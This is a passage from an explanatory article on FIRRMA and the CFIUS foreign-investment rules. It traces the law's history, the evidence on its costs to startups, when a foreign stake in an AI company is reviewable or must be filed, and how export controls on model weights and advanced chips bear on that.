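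Congress took the provision out of FIRRMA and passed a new export control law alongside it in the same title. That law requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" and control their export. Royce told the House that the controls would cover sensitive know-how whatever the kind of deal. Pittenger accepted the change but said both the House and Senate versions were "departures from the original FIRRMA concept".

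The companies' victory was limited. A former official told Bauerle Danzman that industry would have preferred to kill the whole bill and had "lost the overall war", because industry got a stronger export control system in return. In 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on outbound American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and certain AI systems, and they took effect in January 2025.

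### Whether to single out China

The first bill, S. 2098, did not name China, although China dominated the debate. It referred to a "country of special concern", meaning one that poses a significant threat to national security, and did not require CFIUS to keep a list of such countries. It allowed CFIUS to exempt investors from certain other countries, such as those with a mutual defense treaty with the United States.

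According to the NVCA, the Senate version applied to every country that CFIUS did not exempt, while the House version applied only to a small group of countries such as China and Russia. The final Act instead requires CFIUS to write criteria that limit the new powers to certain categories of foreign investors, based on their connections to a foreign country or government. The NVCA expected this to help particular investors, such as a foreign pension fund, more than whole countries. The definitions of reviewable investments name no country, although under the Act CFIUS may consider whether a deal involves a country with a "demonstrated or declared strategic goal" of acquiring a critical technology.

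One practical reason for a rule covering all foreign investors is that a Chinese investor can buy through a fund in another country, as the Lattice case had shown. The drawback is that a Canadian or Japanese investor may have to deal with a law that Congress wrote mainly with China in mind.

The Trump administration supported FIRRMA, and Pittenger thanked Heath Tarbert, an assistant secretary of the Treasury, for long hours of work on the text. In 2018 the President also considered separate restrictions on Chinese investment but decided to back the bill instead, according to the NVCA. CFIUS would therefore judge Chinese investments case by case, as it would those from other countries.

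### Chinese investment before and after the law

Kupor warned that obstacles to foreign investment would send the money to other countries. Chinese investment did fall sharply in 2018, but the timing makes it hard to blame the law alone. The research firm Rhodium Group found that Chinese investment in American startups reached a record early that year and began to fall in May, three months before Trump signed FIRRMA. Chinese direct investment of all kinds fell from $46 billion in 2016 to $5 billion in 2018. Both findings appear in *Chinese Investments in US Startups Drop Amid Wider Scrutiny of Tech Deals*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal article by Brody.

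The fall in direct investment is weak evidence of the effect of the new rules on small stakes. Direct investment consists largely of takeovers and new facilities, and CFIUS could review takeovers long before 2018. The first interim rules under FIRRMA took effect in October 2018, so they covered less than a quarter of the year in which the total fell to $5 billion. In late 2016, China had also tightened its controls on money leaving the country, which reduced its companies' ability to buy abroad.

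The fall in startup investment is more relevant, but it also has several possible causes. The United States and China began imposing tariffs on each other's goods in July 2018. American officials and senators were holding meetings to warn technology executives about Chinese partners, and some startups began to avoid Chinese money. Investors may also have pulled back in May because they expected the bill to pass, in which case the law caused part of the decline before August. Some Chinese-backed firms restructured their investments to avoid review, so the decline may partly reflect deals that were harder to identify.

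An earlier dip in startup deals was probably unrelated. According to Kupor's figures, rounds with a Chinese investor fell 15%, from 305 in 2015 to 260 in 2017. But the total number of American venture rounds fell 23% over the same period, so the share with a Chinese investor rose slightly.

### What the law cost startups

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group for American biotech firms, soon told the Treasury that venture investment in those firms had fallen by 20% while investment in European biotech firms had risen by a similar amount. The group was asking for looser rules, and its figures came from its own internal data.

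*Not on Terra Firma* (2025), by the economist Fiona Paine, provides better evidence. It compares industries that FIRRMA affected with others, before and after the law, which removes the effect of anything that reduced Chinese investment equally in all of them, as China's capital controls may have done. An early version of the rules required investors to notify CFIUS of certain deals involving critical technologies in 27 industries, including biotechnology and semiconductor manufacturing. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025), a review of the research, summarizes the study.

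Chinese venture firms funded about 39% fewer American startups in the affected industries, relative to other industries. The number of startups in the affected industries that received venture money from any investor fell by 10%. Chinese investors had taken part in about 10% of the rounds there. If 39% of those rounds had disappeared and no other investors had stepped in, the total would have fallen by roughly 4%, so the rest of the decline must have come from deals without Chinese investors.

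Paine attributes this to American venture firms losing their Chinese partners. Firms that had invested alongside Chinese ones reduced their investment in American startups by about 29% relative to their investment elsewhere. The reduction was larger for firms that had worked with Chinese investors more often. Startups that had already taken Chinese money also found it harder to raise their next round, perhaps because new investors wondered why an earlier one had not returned.

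These results suggest that the law probably had a cost, but its size is less certain. Tariffs and official warnings may have hit the affected industries harder than others, since the government was most worried about advanced technology. The comparison would then include their effect in its estimate of FIRRMA's. The comparison can also count the same money twice when investors move from affected industries to unaffected ones. If the number of funded startups falls from 100 to 95 in the first group and rises from 100 to 105 in the second, the gap is about 10%, but the total has not changed. Similarly, the 29% could partly reflect American firms investing more abroad.

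The average innovativeness of startups raising their first round also declined in the affected industries. Chinese-backed startups had been as innovative as others before the law, so their loss does not explain the decline. Paine and colleagues suggest that investors who doubt whether a startup can raise money later will choose safer projects now.

The most detailed results are for biotech. After FIRRMA, startups that had Chinese investors were more likely to suspend a drug project or license it to another company, especially if the Chinese investor had led the round or the drug was risky. Some also lost help entering the Chinese market. Startups with Chinese investors had been 22% more likely than others to register drug trials in China.

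Paine also found a possible security benefit in the same industry. She compared American and Chinese startups that were developing similar therapies and shared a Chinese investor. Before the law, when the American company advanced, its Chinese counterpart tended to be further along too. Afterward that link weakened and the Chinese companies fell further behind. One would expect this if investors had been passing on what they learned, though they may also have been giving the Chinese startups less money or attention for other reasons. The review gives no separate results for AI, where a startup may need less time and no clinical trials to bring a product to market, so the costs and the benefit may not carry over.

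## When a foreign stake in an AI company is reviewable

FIRRMA left many of its definitions to the Treasury, which wrote them into Part 800 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) took effect on February 13, 2020. CFIUS kept its power to review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business, in any industry. The rules also cover stakes that don't give control, called "covered investments", but only if the investor is foreign, the company works in one of three sensitive areas, and the stake gives the investor certain rights. The definitions are in sections 800.201 to 800.256 (CustomsMobile reprint, last checked by the site in February 2026).

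### Is the investor foreign?

Foreign governments and individuals who are not US nationals are foreign persons. A company organized under foreign law is a foreign person if it is run from abroad or its shares trade mainly on foreign exchanges, unless it can show that US nationals ultimately own most of its equity. Any entity that a foreign person controls is also a foreign person, wherever it is registered, so the category includes a Delaware subsidiary of a Beijing company.

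FIRRMA did not specify when a venture fund counts as foreign. Under the rules, a fund's principal place of business is where its general partner directs the fund's activities. A fund registered in the Cayman Islands but run from California by Americans is therefore usually not foreign. HAX, the hardware program that Brown and Singh counted as Chinese, would not be foreign just because it works with startups in Shenzhen.

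### Is the company covered?

A covered company is called a TID US business, for technology, infrastructure and data. It must do at least one of the following:

- design, develop, test or make a critical technology
- perform certain functions for listed infrastructure
- hold or collect sensitive personal data of US citizens, directly or through a contractor

The list of critical technologies does not include AI as such. It covers military items, certain nuclear items, dangerous biological agents, and civilian items that the Commerce Department controls under international agreements, to protect regional stability, or to prevent surreptitious listening. It also covers any "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government controls under the export law Congress passed alongside FIRRMA.

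In November 2018, the Commerce Department asked for public comments on 14 categories of emerging technology that might need export controls. One category was AI and machine learning, with examples such as computer vision and natural language processing. The notice did not itself impose any controls.

The control that followed in January 2020 was far narrower, covering software for training a neural network to find objects in satellite images and similar data. A program was covered only if it let the user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, adjust those examples for scale, color and rotation, train the network on them, and then use it to find more. Exporting such a program to any country except Canada required a license. The department controlled the software for regional stability, which made it a critical technology. But it used a temporary category, whose entries lapse after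 a year unless the department renews them.

A startup can also qualify through a product that has little to do with AI, such as encryption software that is on the control lists. But it does not qualify just by using a listed item. In one of the Treasury's examples, a company buys a listed component and checks only that it fits into its own product, which does not make the company a TID US business. By the same reasoning, renting advanced chips to train models does not by itself make a startup a TID US business.

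The infrastructure category covers few AI companies. It includes certain internet exchange points, oil storage facilities and control systems for water utilities. An AI security startup would be covered if it ran the cyber defenses of a listed oil storage facility, but not if it only sold the facility standard security software.

Personal data is the likeliest route for an AI company. The rules list ten categories, including data on health, financial distress and location, face and voice templates, and private messages between users. A company that holds such data is covered if it meets one of three conditions:

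- it has held or collected the data on more than a million people at some point in the past 12 months
- it has a demonstrated objective of doing so, and the data is an integral part of its main products
- it tailors products to national security agencies, the military or their staff, in which case there is no minimum number of people

Identifiable genetic test results also have no minimum.

Private messages are covered only if a main purpose of the product is communication between users, which probably excludes conversations with a chatbot. Such a conversation may still count as health data if the user describes an illness. Names and email addresses alone do not fit any of the categories.

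### Does the stake bring the right kind of access?

The rules kept the three rights listed in FIRRMA, any one of which makes a stake in a covered company reviewable. A board or observer seat is enough, whatever the board discusses. Involvement in substantive decisions about the company's sensitive technology, infrastructure or data is also enough, and "involvement" includes giving advice. The right to advise an AI company on whether to train its models on users' medical questions would probably qualify, because that decision concerns the use of sensitive data.

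Access to technical information is a narrower test, covering only nonpublic information needed to develop or make a critical technology and information about how listed infrastructure works. An investor who learns that a startup has finished a prototype, but gets no technical details, does not have such access.

Under this definition, if a company is covered only because of its users' data, neither its source code nor its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) count as material technical information. A foreign investor could receive both without making a covered investment, as long as it had no board rights and no say in decisions about the data. If the company also made a listed encryption product, only technical information needed for that product would count. For most AI software, the rules therefore cover board seats but not access to the technology, which was Brown and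 Singh's main concern.

### Does an exception apply?

CFIUS exempts noncontrolling investments by certain investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, but it can still review takeovers, such as a British company's purchase of an American startup. An investor qualifies only if at least three-quarters of its directors and board observers are nationals of those countries or the United States, and no shareholder from any other country holds 10% or more. If the investor's shares do not trade mainly on a stock exchange in one of these five countries, owners from the five must hold at least 80%. Investors with certain recent violations of CFIUS, sanctions or export control rules do not qualify.

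Congress wrote the other main exception for foreign limited partners who sit on the advisory committees of American-run funds. Under the eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*, the partner must also have none of the rights that would make a direct stake reviewable. A committee vote to waive a conflict of interest does not normally count as control over the fund's investments.

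### When the investor must file

CFIUS relied on voluntary notices until FIRRMA allowed it to make some filings mandatory. It first did so in a pilot program for deals between November 10, 2018 and February 12, 2020. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 801.213*, the program covered companies that used a critical technology in a listed industry or designed one specifically for such an industry. The 27 listed industries, the same ones Paine studied, included aircraft and semiconductor manufacturing but not software publishing. Paine's estimates of the law's costs therefore do not directly measure its effect on most AI software startups.

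The February 2020 rules kept the industry list for deciding who had to file. On October 15, 2020, the Treasury Department replaced the list with a test of whether the company would need a license to export its critical technology to the investor. The test applies even if the company plans no export. The parties assume the investor is the end user and determine whether a license would be required based on the investor's nationality or principal place of business.

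The parties must also check whether they would need a license to export the startup's critical technology to anyone who holds at least 25% of the votes in the investor. One commenter wanted a threshold of 50%, but the Treasury thought that would miss shareholders with significant influence. The parties must disregard most exceptions to the license requirement, but they can use one that covers many common encryption products, so a startup with no other critical technology can often avoid mandatory filing.

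The license test does not apply to companies covered only for their data or infrastructure, but a separate test applies to all TID US businesses. Under this test, the parties must file if an investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in the business and a single foreign government, other than that of an excepted country, holds at least 49% of the votes in the investor. If the investor is a fund run by a general partner, the 49% threshold applies to the government's interest in the general partner.

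The parties must file a short declaration, or a full notice if they prefer, at least 30 days before the deal closes. A startup that sells a convertible note with no special rights does not have to file at that point. If the investor will later receive a board seat, the parties must file at least 30 days before it gets the seat.

As of August 2026, the eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* still included an outdated example. In it, a foreign investor has a 4% stake and a board observer but does not have to file because the company's technology was not designed for a listed industry. The Treasury abolished that test in 2020. Under the rules, examples do not change the meaning of the text, so an investor who relied on this one could miss a mandatory filing.

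### Three invented cases

Suppose a Chinese internet company buys 4% of an American startup and gets a board observer. The startup has developed a language model that answers medical questions. It has no encryption software or other software on the control lists, and no connection to listed infrastructure. Whether CFIUS can review the stake depends on the identifiable health data the startup holds, assuming some of it belongs to US citizens.

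| People whose health data the startup holds | Reviewable? |
|---|---|
| 200,000, with no plan to exceed a million | No |
| 200,000, with advanced plans to reach two million | Yes |
| 900,000 now, but 1.1 million earlier in the year | Yes |
| 3 million | Yes |
| 5,000 soldiers who use a version tailored to the military | Yes |

In the first row, CFIUS could not review the stake even though the observer could hear about the startup's research at every board meeting. In the second, the startup might have shown investors a forecast of two million users and begun expanding its staff and computer systems to serve them. In the third, the startup could avoid review by showing that it would no longer be able to hold or collect data on more than a million people when the deal closes. Filing is voluntary in all the reviewable cases because the startup has no critical technology and the stake is well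 below 25%.

Suppose the same investor buys 4% of a satellite-imagery startup, again with a board observer. The startup's software matches the January 2020 entry, which is in force when they sign, so the software is a critical technology. The parties must file because the observer also makes the stake a covered investment and sending the software to China would require a license. If the software could apply a trained network but not train one, it would not match the entry, and the stake would be reviewable only if the startup qualified in another way.

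A Canadian investor with a 12% Chinese shareholder would not qualify for the exemption because the Chinese holding exceeds 10%, so CFIUS could review its stake. But filing would be voluntary, because the startup would not need a license to export its technology to Canada. If the Chinese shareholder held 25% of the votes in the investor, filing would be mandatory.

In the third case, a California venture fund buys 12% of the satellite-imagery startup and takes a board seat. An American general partner runs the fund alone, and a Chinese limited partner supplied 30% of its money. The fund is not a foreign person, so its purchase is not reviewable. The limited partner indirectly holds 3.6% of the startup, but this stake is not a covered investment if the partner receives only financial reports.

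If the fund's investment gives the limited partner access to the startup's confidential technical papers, the partner's indirect stake becomes reviewable and filing is mandatory. If the partner can veto the fund's investments, it controls the fund, which then counts as a foreign person. CFIUS could then review the fund's own 12% stake.

### Model weights and AI chips

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added the weights of certain advanced AI models to the export control lists as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted exports of advanced chips. The new entry applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It excluded models with published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best of those, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

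Gayed (2026) noted in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that the bureau controlled the weights for regional stability. That made them a critical technology under the CFIUS definition, and a company that developed such a model would have been a TID US business for that reason alone. An investor from a country such as Japan might have had to file with CFIUS before taking an observer's seat. The rule let companies from the United States and certain allied countries export weights without a license, but that exception was not among those that count for CFIUS filing.

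It was never clear, though, whether companies had to comply with the control on weights. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, with a general compliance date of May 15, according to the GAO. That May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the GAO decided that this announcement was a rule too, and that the department should have submitted it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

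The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule that had added model weights to the export control list on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirmed that the entry was removed. A model's weights are therefore no longer a critical technology merely because the model is very powerful. However, CFIUS generally decides whether a filing is mandatory using the control lists from the date the parties signed, so the old entry could still matter for a deal signed in October 2026 that has not yet closed.

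The November rule also affects foreign investment in AI chip designers, although its purpose was to control exports. It ended the worldwide license requirement for advanced chips but imposed one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau saw a high risk that buyers would divert chips elsewhere. Because mandatory CFIUS filing depends on whether exporting the technology to the investor's country would require a license, a Singaporean investor who wants a board seat at an American startup designing such chips would now generally have to file, while a Japanese investor with no large shareholder from a restricted country generally would not.

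### Different treatment for allies and China

President Trump's America First Investment Policy, issued in February 2025, called for closer CFIUS scrutiny of Chinese investment and encouraged investors from allied countries that avoid partnering with American adversaries, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). It also called for the Treasury to create a faster process for allied investors, including sovereign wealth funds, according to Pillsbury.

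The Treasury responded in May 2025 with plans for a Known Investor Program, in which investors give CFIUS detailed information about themselves before they file a deal. It began testing the program with frequent filers. In February 2026, it asked for public comments on a version with strict eligibility conditions, according to Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a “Fast Track” CFIUS Known Investor* (2026). The program was still a pilot in July 2026. CFIUS stated that the program would not change which deals the committee can review. Investors in the program may get an answer sooner, but they must still file when filing is mandatory.

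The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed in October, concern American investment abroad, which is a separate regime.

### A leading AI developer today

Suppose an American AI developer worth $500 billion sells a 1% stake to a foreign investor for $5 billion. The developer runs a popular chatbot and almost certainly holds health data or another listed kind of data on more than a million people. That data would make it a TID US business even though its model weights are no longer on the control lists. If the investor gets the right to appoint a board observer and no exception applies, CFIUS can review the stake.

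Filing would usually be voluntary, but it would be mandatory if the developer also designed its own advanced chips and would need a license to export them to the investor. A sovereign wealth fund would not have to file under the foreign-government test unless it bought at least 25% of the votes, which would cost about $125 billion if votes matched shares. Filing voluntarily may still be worthwhile, because CFIUS could otherwise open a review after the deal closed.

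If the investor received only its shares and regular financial reports, CFIUS could not review the purchase, despite the $5 billion price. Under the current rules, an observer's seat on the board would be enough to make the stake reviewable as a covered investment, but a copy of the model's weights alone would not, unless the weights matched another entry on the control lists. The developer has strong commercial reasons to refuse a request for the weights.
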